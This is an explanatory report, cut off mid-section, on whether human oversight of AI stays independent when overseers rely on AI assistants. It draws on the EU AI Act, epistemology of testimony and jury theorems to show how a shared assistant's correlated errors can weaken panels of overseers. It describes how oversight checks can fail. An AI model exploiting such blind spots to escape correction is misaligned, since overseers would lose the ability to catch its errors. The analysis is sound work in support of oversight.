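# Whether human oversight of AI stays independent when overseers think through AI

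## Human oversight of AI and the overseers who use AI

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, restrict or stop it. Hospitals, banks, employers and public agencies use AI in decisions with serious consequences, and lawmakers and companies commonly respond to the risk by making a person responsible for checking the system. These overseers increasingly use AI themselves. They ask a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to write answers to requests) to summarise the evidence about a system or draft their verdict on it. If the language model makes the same mistakes as the system under review, overseers may catch fewer of them than they appear to.

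### What oversight is and who does it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to appoint and train the overseers, so an employee who happens to notice an odd output doesn't count as one. The definition also allows for technology that supports the oversight, which could include AI.

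Whether someone counts as an overseer also depends on their role in the decision process. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish gates (people who must act before the process can produce a result) from switches (people who can block or change the result of a process that runs without them). They count only switches as overseers. A clerk who has to click "approve" on every case, and does so without thinking, is part of the process whatever their job title. One person can hold both roles, such as a driver who chooses the destination and also has to take over when the automatic steering fails. Baum and Laux treat that overlap as a hazard because a person who runs a process can lose the critical distance they need to judge it.

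Oversight happens at several levels. In Gaube and colleagues' example of a hospital that uses AI to read scans, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report, a system designer watches for declining accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can order the model to be retrained. Further from the system, safety evaluators test a model, scientists review research on it, and legislators and regulators decide what its maker may do. Baum and Laux's definition covers only people who supervise a system in operation, but the question of independence arises for all of these roles. In this report, "overseer" therefore means anyone whose job includes checking, approving, limiting or regulating an AI system, and "overseen system" means the AI system that an overseer has to check.

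### Detection, authority and accountability

Developers and policymakers expect oversight to serve several purposes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists preventing harmful operations, pursuing ethical priorities and complying with the law. These purposes rely on three functions, and an overseer may perform one without the others: detecting errors, exercising the authority to decide or to stop the system, and answering for what happened.

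Detecting an error often takes more than comparing an output with the right answer. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its figures fell within the scientists' tolerance, so it would have passed on output alone. When the team went through the procedure, they found that the agent had used one fly's data to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

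Authority concerns what overseers may do and what happens to them if they do it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser there could have spotted a mistake but left it uncorrected. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adds a less obvious kind of authority, the power to decide what a system should do. A tool that checks a system against its specification cannot detect that the specification itself is wrong.

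Accountability attaches to a named person or organisation. Ghanem points out that it influences decisions as well as assigning responsibility for them afterwards, since people decide differently when they expect to have to justify the decision. It can also remain when the other two functions are lost. Passi and Singh borrow the phrase "moral crumple zones" for people who are blamed for failures they had no practical means to prevent.

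Only detection clearly depends on statistical independence. Two sources are statistically independent if, given the truth of the matter, an error by one doesn't change the probability that the other errs. Suppose an AI system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and its overseer would fail to recognise an error in 100 of the same 1,000. If the two sets of 100 are unrelated, about ten errors get past the overseer. If they are the same cases, all 100 do, even though the overseer is no less competent.

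A stop order halts the system whether the official who signs it thought alone, copied a colleague or followed a chatbot, and the official is accountable for it in each case. Organisational independence protects the official's freedom to sign by keeping the overseer and the overseen organisation separate in employer, money and management. In practice, though, authority and accountability still depend on detecting problems. As Passi and Singh remark, a pause button does not help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

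### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, the first major law on AI, makes oversight a legal duty for the systems that it classes as high-risk. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page obliges providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

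- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The first three items help overseers detect problems, and the last two give them authority to act. The rest of their authority comes from the organisations that use the systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, these organisations must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also suspend a system, and inform its provider and the public authorities, when they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental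 rights.

Article 14 comes closest to requiring independence in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can lift this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work. The text does not specify whether two people who consult the same software have verified a match "separately".

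Article 14's clause on automation bias requires only that overseers be in a position to stay aware of the bias, but awareness may not prevent it. Ghanem cites findings that the bias affects experts as well as novices and is hard to reduce through training. The clause also covers only the output of the high-risk system. Article 14 has no similar provision for a separate general-purpose chatbot that the overseer uses to help with the checking.

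None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, on 2 August 2026. Six days before then, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028.

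### What an assistant does for an overseer

An assistant is the AI tool that an overseer uses to read, reason or write. It may be the system being overseen, a related model from the same company, or a product unrelated to that system or company.

Passi and Singh describe a system of five AI agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, and an overseer with fifty such logs to review will want a summary.

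An assistant can do several jobs for an overseer besides summarising. Before it summarises, it usually retrieves the documents, test results or precedents that bear on the question. It can argue for or against approving a system, and draft the report, review or clause of a bill that will express the overseer's judgment. It can also recommend a verdict, or grade the overseen system's answers one by one. Evaluators may hand over grading entirely when a test contains thousands of answers.

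The assistant's influence is easier to see in some of these jobs than in others. An overseer can see a recommendation and disagree with it, but has no sign that a search missed a document. The EDPS similarly says that decision-support software in general selects the relevant data and draws inferences from them before a person sees a suggestion, which means much of the decision has already been made.

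An assisted judgment is one an overseer forms with an assistant's summaries, arguments, drafts or recommendations. An unassisted judgment is one the overseer forms and records without AI help on that matter.

In an invented case, an official in a national AI office has to decide whether a company may sell a new model to hospitals. The official asks the office's AI assistant, which runs on the same company's previous model, for a recommendation and a two-page summary of the company's 400-page safety report. According to the report, the new model gave no dangerous dosage advice in testing, but an appendix shows that every test question concerned an adult. Both models learned from much the same data, in which adult doses are the normal case. As a result, the new model sometimes gives adult doses for children, and the old model leaves the appendix out of its summary as a minor detail, so the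 official approves the sale.

Nobody has lied, and the office takes no money or orders from the company. The official could have refused and will answer for the approval, so authority and accountability are intact. But the check failed exactly where the system was weak. A colleague reading the appendix unaided might have noticed the gap, but with 400 pages to read in two days, they might never have reached the appendix.

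### The argument that oversight loses its independence

The worry behind this example has the form of a short argument:

1. Oversight works partly because the checker errs in different places from the system checked.
2. Overseers now form many of their judgments with AI assistants.
3. Judgments formed in this way take on the AI's errors, including errors that the overseen system also makes.
4. So oversight loses part of its value.

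Baum and Laux come close to this argument. They distinguish judgments a person forms independently of a system from those formed through it. In their view, effective oversight requires an assessment at least partly independent of the system under scrutiny, and thinking through the system erodes that independence. Their example is an intensive-care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that the clinician perceives risk in the system's terms, even when overriding it.

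Premise 1 is familiar from software security. If a developer overlooks a flaw, a reviewer may catch it, and if the reviewer misses it too, a tester may still find it. Ghanem explains that the protection comes from the low chance that all of them fail in the same place. Mitchell and colleagues similarly write that a human in the loop is a solution only "if the human can independently see into the loop". The premise depends on whether a reviewer's mistakes coincide with those of the particular system under review. It does not require people to be better judges than machines, or even to be independent of one another; Ghanem concedes that programmers with similar training make similar mistakes. Working out how much protection different errors provide is a problem in probability theory. It requires an exact definition of independence and then the jury theorems, which describe when a group of judges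 does better than its members and how much of that advantage remains when every judge consults the same AI.

Premise 2 is a claim about current practice that can be tested in scientific peer review, legislatures and the agencies that regulate AI. The phrase "with AI assistants" covers very different amounts of help. For example, a reviewer who has a language model correct the grammar of a finished review has not used it to form the judgment. Regulators may also depend on the industry's tools and expertise for the evidence they examine.

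Most of the dispute is over premise 3, which contains two claims. The first is that overseers absorb the assistant's errors. Ghanem holds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine, and experiments on automation bias can measure how far this is true. Deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided, could make the effect persist after the overseer stops using the tool. The second claim is that the assistant errs on the same cases as the overseen system. If it doesn't, an overseer who believes everything the assistant says will still pick up mistakes, but not the ones that would make them miss the overseen system's flaws. Researchers can measure whether AI models share mistakes and whether changing vendors helps.

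Two philosophical arguments would support premise 3 even without the measurements. The first is based on the extended mind thesis, which holds that tools outside the body can literally be parts of a person's mind. Its conclusion is that an overseer who thinks with AI has become part of what needs checking. The second is that this kind of oversight is epistemically circular, meaning that it relies on a source to establish that the same source is reliable.

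Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because AI assistance can add more value to oversight than it removes. In the earlier example of a system with 100 errors in 1,000 cases, an overseer working alone might have time to find only 40 errors, scattered without any pattern. With an assistant from the system's own maker, the same overseer might find 70, and the 30 left might be exactly the errors that the two models share. The assisted check is then less independent but catches more errors. Whether it is also safer depends on what the 30 missed errors are and on whether anyone else will look for them without that assistant. Proposals to keep some judgment unassisted rest on different guesses about these two questions than proposals for stronger AI-assisted oversight, in which AI critiques and debates help people judge work that they could not judge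 well alone.

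## What it means for a judgment to be independent

People who call a check on an AI system "independent" may mean any of four things. Two have come up already: organisational independence, which separates the checker from the organisation under review, and statistical independence, which means that two sources' errors are unrelated, given the truth. The other two are:

- Causal independence: neither judgment helped to produce the other.
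- Discriminating acceptance: the person accepted a claim but would have rejected it had it been false.

Organisational independence is the easiest kind to verify, which is probably why standards rely on it. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, reserves the term "independent verification" for organisations with technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Ghanem objects that two organisations can meet these conditions and still license the same language model, and so share its blind spots. Even a regulator with no ties to industry could therefore lack the other three kinds of independence.

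### The second copy of the newspaper

Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), imagines someone who is unsure whether they have remembered a train's departure time correctly and checks by picturing the timetable page. The pictured page can confirm the time only if their memory of it is correct, and they have nothing to test that memory against. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true. He was discussing whether a word could have a meaning that only its user knows, but his principle that "justification consists in appealing to something independent" is more general.

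A second copy of a newspaper can expose a smudged figure or a missing page in the first, but not a reporter's mistake, because every copy contains it. Similarly, asking a language model the same question twice may reveal that the first answer was a fluke, but not that the model gets the question wrong every time.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, analyzes the problem in terms of probability. He asks how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree, when the layperson knows too little to judge the subject directly. One obvious method is to count how many other experts take each side. Goldman objects with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement gives an outsider no further reason to believe him.

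The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts' acceptance of it. The likelihood ratio of both acceptances together is

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

The first fraction is the weight of X's opinion, and the second is the weight Y's opinion adds. If Y follows X blindly, Y is certain to agree whether or not H is true, so the second fraction is 1 divided by 1, and Y's opinion adds nothing. Goldman points out that the fraction is still 1 if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same for true and false claims. He calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". For Y's agreement to count, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X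 is right than when X is wrong, which is discriminating acceptance as a matter of degree.

An example in Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) poses a problem for measuring independence by counting disagreements. A student in a logic exam rolls a die, copies a neighbour's answer if it lands on one to five, and writes the opposite if it lands on six. If the neighbour is right five times in six, the student is right about 72% of the time and sometimes disagrees with the neighbour. But someone who has already seen the neighbour's answer learns only how the die fell from the student's answer. Similarly, an overseer who overrides one AI recommendation in six hasn't shown any independence unless they override bad recommendations more often than good ones.

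### How much a second report is worth

Suppose an official thinks a company's safety claim has a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. Two reports then endorse the claim. Each report's author, working alone, would endorse 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so such an endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4. The first report multiplies the odds by 4, making them 1 to 1, or 50%. The effect of the second depends on how its author reached the same conclusion.

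| Second report | Chance it agrees if the claim is true | Chance it agrees if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio it adds | Belief after both reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent of the first | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Copies the first half the time | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Always copies the first | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

In the middle row, the second author agrees automatically half the time. Otherwise they judge for themselves, endorsing 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Overall, they endorse 90% of true claims (50% + 40%) and 60% of false ones (50% + 10%).

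An official who mistakes a copied report for an independent one will therefore be 80% confident when the evidence supports only 50%. Partial copying makes approvals less informative, but objections remain as informative as before. If the author who copies half the time rejects the claim after the first report endorsed it, the official can tell that this verdict wasn't copied. The rejection then counts in full, and the official's confidence falls from 50% back to 20%.

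The phrase "given the truth" matters in the definition of statistical independence because accurate sources often agree whether or not they are independent. Barnett notes that two people who are each right five times in six must reach the same answer at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met. Frequent agreement between an overseer and an assistant is therefore weak evidence of dependence, while agreement on wrong answers is much stronger evidence.

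### When a follower's agreement still counts

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle and gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers. Alves and Posselt explain his counterexample in their survey of the debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. In it, some sensible people repeat a weather forecaster's prediction because they know the forecaster's record. They may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging forecasters, so their trust in this one gives others a reason to trust the forecaster too.

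Jennifer Lackey made a related argument in 2013, which Barnett describes and then replies to. She distinguishes people who merely parrot a source from people who rely on it autonomously, meaning they assess its reliability, watch for contrary evidence and compare its claims with what they already believe. In her view, an autonomous believer adds support even when the belief rests entirely on someone else's word. Someone who merely parrots a source adds none, but Lackey attributes this to that person's irrationality and concludes that we don't need a general rule against counting dependent opinions.

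Barnett answers with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people tell a chicken's sex from its strut, and one person tells it from its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies their method perfectly. If the millions say "male" and the one says "female", an onlooker who knows all this has no reason to favor the millions. The millions' verdicts together count as one, because anyone who knew their method and one of their answers could have predicted the rest. They could have discovered the method separately, so judgments can be causally independent without being statistically independent.

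Barnett says that when people vet a source before copying it, their copying gives an onlooker new evidence only if the onlooker doesn't already know how the vetting turned out. In that case, the copying shows that the vetting went well.

This seems right, and it is consistent with Goldman's formula. To an onlooker, Coady's sensible people aren't non-discriminating reflectors, because a forecaster with a good record is more likely both to be right and to have followers, so a follower is more likely to agree when the forecast is true. But this agreement is only evidence that the forecaster is reliable in general. It doesn't help the onlooker judge whether the forecaster is wrong today.

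This is a serious limitation for oversight. Suppose half of the assistants on the market are right 90% of the time and the other half are right 50% of the time, and an official can't tell which kind the office has. If a claim is as likely to be true as false, the assistant's endorsement makes it 70% likely. If the official then learns that a careful colleague has tested the assistant and found it to be one of the good ones, the figure rises to 90%. But if the colleague adopts the assistant's verdicts from then on, the colleague will miss every error it still makes, and an overseer's job is to catch those errors. Having a thousand officials rely on the assistant adds little if one procurement office chose it for all of them, because their reliance reflects a single test.

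### Three overseers with the same assistant

Three officials at a public agency with no ties to the company under review all have organisational independence, but they may use an AI assistant in different ways. The first pastes the assistant's verdict into the file. The second asks the assistant for its full argument and checks each step. The third writes down a verdict before consulting the assistant.

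An official who pastes in the assistant's verdict adds no independent judgment, because the official would have pasted the opposite verdict just as readily. The file contains two endorsements, but in the worked example they justify a belief of 50%.

The official who checks each step isn't causally independent, because the assistant's argument led to the verdict. Goldman nevertheless counts this as one of two ways a second opinion can add support: Y listens to X's reasons, looks for objections X never considered, and agrees only after finding answers to them. How much support this adds depends on how many of the assistant's false endorsements the official catches. If the official in the worked example never rejects a true claim, catching half of them gives the official's agreement a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises belief from 50% to 67%. Catching three-quarters gives a ratio of 4, the same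 as the independent report. An overseer who depends on the assistant can therefore provide stronger evidence than one who doesn't, by catching more than three-quarters. But Barnett observes that double-checking that never changes an answer is equivalent to blind copying.

Step-by-step checking also catches missing evidence much less reliably than bad reasoning. In the earlier hospital example, the assistant's summary left out the appendix showing that every test question concerned an adult. Each sentence in the summary could still have been accurate, and an official who checked them one by one would have approved them all.

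The third official's first verdict is causally independent of the assistant's. This is Goldman's other route, where Y's path to the belief bypasses X's, as with two eyewitnesses or two separate experiments. Causal independence doesn't ensure statistical independence. The official and the assistant may both have relied on the company's own test results, or the official may have picked up the assistant's way of seeing risk from earlier cases, like Baum and Laux's clinician. Nor does it ensure discriminating acceptance, since a hurried official might have guessed. If the official changes the verdict after consulting the assistant, the revised verdict may well be more accurate, but it is no longer causally independent. An agency that wants to know whether two separate judgments agreed therefore has to keep the first verdict on file.

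### Two sources and a set of cases

Independence is different from accuracy, and an overseer needs some of both. A coin toss is independent of every AI system, but it is useless as a check because it lands heads as often for false claims as for true ones. People who believe whatever a guru says will be accurate if he is well informed, but consulting them adds nothing to consulting him.

Independence also differs from neutrality. An engineer from a rival company may badly want a system to fail, and so may find flaws that the assistant misses. The official who pastes verdicts may have no stake in the outcome and still not be independent. Goldman treats bias as a separate ground for distrust, one that matters most when two experts contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie. Originality is a poor guide to independence too. Everyone in Barnett's example might have invented the strut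 method for themselves without being independent, while two witnesses who give the same dull account of a car crash are independent if they saw it from different windows.

Statistical independence is a relation, not a trait that one person can have, however independent-minded they are. Ghanem defines it for a pair of roles over the range of cases they have to handle, so the same checker may be independent of one system and correlated with another.

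The range of cases matters because some are hard for everybody. In the earlier example, the system made 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and about ten got past the overseer when the system's and overseer's failures were unrelated. Suppose instead that 500 of the cases are easy and 500 are hard, and that the system's error rate and the overseer's miss rate are both 2% on the easy cases and 18% on the hard ones. The system then makes 10 errors on easy cases and 90 on hard ones. The overseer misses 2% of the 10 and 18% of the 90, so about 16 errors get through, even though neither party influenced the other and their failures are unrelated within each group.

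In Ghanem's formula, the share of cases in which an error escapes is the product of the two average failure rates plus their covariance, which measures how far the two rates rise and fall together from case to case. Here the product is 1% and the covariance is 0.64%, which gives the 16 errors in 1,000 cases. If the agency tested the same pair only on easy cases, it would find no correlation, but that result would not hold for a workload that included the hard ones.

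## Jury theorems when every judge consults the same AI

Organisations often guard against one overseer's mistakes by asking several people and going with the majority. In 1785 the French philosopher Condorcet published the first jury theorem, which describes how the accuracy of a majority vote depends on the size of the group. His theorem assumes that the members err independently. Later versions relax that assumption, so we can use them to calculate what a panel gains or loses when all its members consult the same AI assistant.

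### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet considered a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, where one option is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives two assumptions:

- Competence: every member has the same probability p of being right, and p is above 1/2.
- Independence: the members' errors are statistically independent.

If both hold, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows (through odd sizes, which avoid ties), and it approaches 100%.

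The majority's accuracy rises with the size of the panel because adding two members helps more often than it hurts. The newcomers can change the result only if the existing majority leads by one vote and they both vote against it. In those close cases, they turn a wrong majority into a right one with probability (1 − p)p², and a right one into a wrong one with probability p(1 − p)². If p is 0.7, these are 14.7% and 6.3%. Accuracy approaches 100% by the law of large numbers. In a very large group, the share of members who are right will be very close to p, so the majority will be correct if p is above 1/2.

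A large group can reliably reach a correct majority even if each member is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, calculates that 10,000 people who are each right 51% of the time reach a correct majority 98% of the time. In a more realistic panel of eleven overseers who are each right 70% of the time, the probability that at least six are right is about 92%.

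### Eleven overseers with one assistant

In 1989, Boland, Proschan and Tong added an "opinion leader" to the jury theorem. The leader doesn't vote, but each member copies the leader's choice with a fixed probability and otherwise judges alone. They assumed the leader and members were equally accurate. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) describes later versions without this assumption, and dropping it makes the model a good fit for an AI assistant.

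Suppose the eleven overseers share an assistant that is right 80% of the time. In each case, every overseer adopts the assistant's verdict with probability 0.6 and otherwise judges alone. Each overseer's accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, since 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76.

The majority's accuracy depends on whether the assistant is right:

- When it is right (80% of cases), each overseer is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, and the majority is right 99.9% of the time.
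- When it is wrong (20% of cases), only overseers who judge alone can be right, so each has a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The majority is right 5.8% of the time.

The majority is right in about 81% of cases overall (0.8 × 99.9% + 0.2 × 5.8%), down from 92%, even though each overseer has become more accurate.

The next table repeats the calculation for other panel sizes. In its last column, each overseer has their own assistant, also right 80% of the time, and the assistants' errors are unrelated.

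| Panel size | No assistant | One shared assistant | A separate assistant each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 76% | 76% |
| 3 | 78% | 81% | 85% |
| 5 | 84% | 82% | 91% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| 51 | 99.9% | 80% | over 99.9% |

The overseers in the last two columns are equally accurate as individuals and rely on AI equally often, so the difference between 81% and 97% for a panel of eleven comes entirely from sharing the assistant's mistakes. But a panel of three does better with the shared assistant than with none, because three members are too few to reliably correct one another's errors.

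As the panel grows, its accuracy with the shared assistant approaches the assistant's own accuracy of 80%. In a very large panel, almost exactly 88% of members are right when the assistant is right and 28% when it is wrong, so the majority is right if and only if the assistant is. Adding members averages out their individual errors but not the assistant's.

### How many followers a wrong assistant needs

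Let f be the share of a large panel that follows the assistant. When the assistant is wrong, only the remaining 1 − f can be right, and a proportion p of them are. The wrong verdict therefore wins when

(1 − f)p < 1/2, or equivalently f > 1 − 1/(2p)

For overseers who are right 70% of the time, the threshold is 28.6%. If a smaller share of them follow the assistant, a large enough panel is almost always right whatever the assistant says. If a larger share do, the panel's accuracy approaches the assistant's as the panel grows. The panel of eleven is more likely than not to defeat a wrong verdict from the assistant if three overseers follow it, but not if four do. With three followers, at least six of the other eight overseers must be right, which has a 55% chance. With four, at least six of the other seven must be right, and the chance drops to 33%.

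The threshold is higher when overseers are more skilled, but it is only 44% when they are right 90% of the time. It never reaches 50%, because if half the panel follows a wrong assistant, the other judges can at best tie the vote, even if they are always right. Cato and Inoue (2022), in *Are good leaders truly good?*, report a threshold of 9% for voters who are right 55% of the time.

Models without a leader describe dependence through correlations between votes. Krishna Ladha's 1992 version of the theorem, for example, restricts the average correlation between pairs of voters. Karge shows how to translate between the two approaches. If q is the assistant's accuracy and m is each overseer's accuracy when using it, the correlation between two overseers' votes is

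f² × q(1 − q) / (m(1 − m))

The correlation is 0.32 in the eleven-overseer example but only 0.07 at the 28.6% threshold, which an agency could easily dismiss. The correlation matters more as the panel grows, because averaging cancels out independent errors but not shared ones.

### Independence without contact

People can make the same mistakes without influencing one another, as in Barnett's chicken example. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013) traces this to common causes, such as sunny weather that makes every juror see more good in a defendant. An AI assistant that every judge consults is another common cause.

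A theorist can restore independence by considering only cases with the same common causes, such as those where the assistant gave the same wrong verdict. But the competence assumption then tends to fail, because most people are wrong when the evidence is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "fundamental tension" between Condorcet's two assumptions.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) allowed for misleading cases and proved that large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. A very large group's accuracy equals the share of cases in which members are more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share in which they are equally likely to be right or wrong. For overseers who share an assistant, this again gives the 80% limit.

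The claim that larger groups are better also requires that members' chance of being right be above 50% by any given margin at least as often as it is below 50% by the same margin. The eleven overseers don't meet this condition. Their chance of being right is 28%, or 22 points below half, on a fifth of cases, but it is never 72%, or 22 points above half. So a panel of eleven can do slightly worse than a panel of five.

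### Overseers who can tell when the assistant is wrong

The overseers discussed so far follow the assistant blindly, like Goldman's "non-discriminating reflectors". Estlund argues that people who follow more wisely can share an opinion leader and remain independent of one another. He imagines a reader who votes with the *New York Times* editorials seven times out of ten and can detect the paper's blind spots well enough to differ on the right three occasions.

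This kind of selective acceptance could make a large difference to the eleven overseers' accuracy. Suppose they adopt the assistant's verdict 60% of the time when it is right but only 20% of the time when it is wrong. Each is then right in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the cases where the assistant errs, and the majority is right in 66% of them. The majority's overall accuracy is 93%, slightly better than with no assistant. Because 56% is above half, the majority's accuracy would approach 100% as the panel grew.

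Estlund's stronger claim is that such overseers could be fully independent, but full independence is harder to achieve than he suggests. In one of his examples, two voters have a leader who is right 80% of the time. Estlund says that whether one voter is right is independent of whether the other is, both overall and within the cases where the leader is right or wrong. His own figures contradict this. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right half the time, so independence would require both to be right in 25% of those cases, but they are both right in only 23.75%.

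Changing the figures in the example would not fix it unless the change also altered how the voters use the leader. If the leader is the only link between two equally accurate voters, the covariance of their correctness is q(1 − q)(a − b)², where q is the probability that the leader is right, a is the voters' accuracy when the leader is right, and b is their accuracy when the leader is wrong. For a fallible leader, this is zero only if a equals b. Overseers who share nothing except an assistant are therefore independent only if they are as accurate when it is wrong as when it is right. People who rely on an assistant will rarely meet that standard, but a large panel of them can still be reliable as long as each member is right more than half the time when the assistant is wrong.

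### When the best policy is to follow

A sufficiently accurate assistant reverses the result. If it is right 97% of the time, eleven overseers who always follow it are also right 97% of the time, compared with 92% without it. Insisting on independent judgment would then reduce accuracy. The accuracy an assistant needs to match an unassisted panel rises with the panel's size, from about 92% for eleven overseers to about 99.9% for fifty-one.

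An assistant that is more accurate than any one overseer but less accurate than the panel can improve each overseer's judgment while making the panel worse. Cato and Inoue show that voters who know how accurate everyone is, and want to be right as often as possible, will always follow a leader who is more accurate than they are. If the eleven overseers reason this way about an assistant that is right 80% of the time, each overseer's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but the panel's falls from 92% to 80%. They would ignore an assistant that was right 65% of the time, and the panel would stay at 92%. Cato and Inoue conclude that good leaders may be bad for a group and bad leaders good. An agency could likewise make its panel less accurate by buying a more accurate assistant.

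Overall accuracy can also be the wrong measure for oversight. Suppose the overseen system makes errors in 50 of 1,000 cases, and an assistant from the same company misjudges 30 of the 1,000. If 25 of those 30 are system errors it fails to recognise, overseers who follow it will miss half of the system's errors. An unassisted panel that is right 92% of the time on every kind of case would miss about four and raise about 76 false alarms. The assistant makes fewer mistakes in total, but it is the worse check if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

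### What discussion and several assistants change

Deliberation can make each person more accurate, so it does not necessarily make a shared assistant more dangerous, even though it also makes people's opinions more alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deliberation should usually improve accuracy because people pool their evidence, although a group can also pool misleading evidence or follow a bad leader.

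When the shared assistant is wrong, on average three of the eleven overseers are right, and there is a 97% chance that at least one is. In a simple vote, the majority usually outvotes them. In a discussion, one of them could point to the appendix that the assistant left out of its summary, as in the earlier hospital example. This depends on somebody having read something other than the summary, because groups whose members all have the same sources gain little from talking.

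Using several assistants also helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose the agency splits the eleven overseers into groups of four, four and three and gives each group its own assistant. If all three assistants are right 80% of the time and err independently, the panel's accuracy rises from 81% to about 92%, roughly what it was without AI. If the three always err on the same cases, accuracy stays at 81%. How often models from different companies err together is an empirical question.

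Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that adding advisers also increases visible disagreement. If twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two of them dissent in 61% of cases. An agency that treated such splits as a malfunction might replace a good set of advisers with a more uniform one. Unusually frequent agreement can be a worse sign than these splits, because fewer splits than independence predicts, after allowing for easy questions and differences in accuracy, are evidence that the advisers share errors.

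### Where real panels depart from the theorem

Jury theorems apply only to questions with a correct answer that doesn't depend on who decides or how. One such question is whether a model gives children adult doses. Whether the model's benefits justify its risks depends partly on values, and philosophers dispute whether such questions have correct answers. If there is no correct answer, a shared assistant can't make the panel less accurate, though it might narrow the range of values the members bring. Sasahara and colleagues say that deciding whether a question has a factual answer is a matter of governance and shouldn't be left to an AI system alone.

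The theorems also assume that people vote for what they believe. A member who cares only about the panel's decision might reason that their vote matters only when the others are evenly split. If the overseers share an assistant, the other ten split five–five with probability 0.3% when the assistant is right and 8.4% when it is wrong. Given such a split, the assistant is wrong with probability 86%, so a strategic overseer should vote against it even if their own judgment agrees with it. If everybody did this, the panel would reject the verdicts of an assistant that is right 80% of the time. But the reasoning assumes that everyone else votes sincerely, so it no longer holds if everybody follows it. Many overseers would probably vote sincerely anyway, since people also care about expressing their honest opinion.

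Unequal skill is a more ordinary problem. If a specialist who is right 95% of the time votes with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 82% of the time. Giving the specialist's vote more weight can solve this, provided the agency knows who the specialist is. A shared assistant that is right 80% of the time would improve both colleagues' accuracy if they always followed it. If the specialist followed it too, the panel would lose the one member who could reliably correct the assistant's mistakes.

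## Whether AI assistants make the same mistakes as the systems they help check

Three assistants restored the panel of eleven to its unassisted accuracy only because their errors were unrelated. Similarly, when one official uses one assistant, the assistant can expose the overseen system's errors only where it doesn't share them. Experiments show that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so an assistant bought from a different company may still share the system's errors.

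### Why models from different companies err alike

Language models learn mostly from text, and companies collect much of it from the same public sources. If those sources are wrong about something or rarely mention it, as with children's doses in the earlier hospital example, every model that learned from them may have the same error or gap.

Some models also derive from the same earlier model. A company can take another company's published base model and train it further for its own product. It can also train a new model on an older model's answers, a method called distillation, which can pass on errors along with skills. Developers tune even unrelated models in similar ways, rewarding similar kinds of answers and aiming for good scores on the same public tests.

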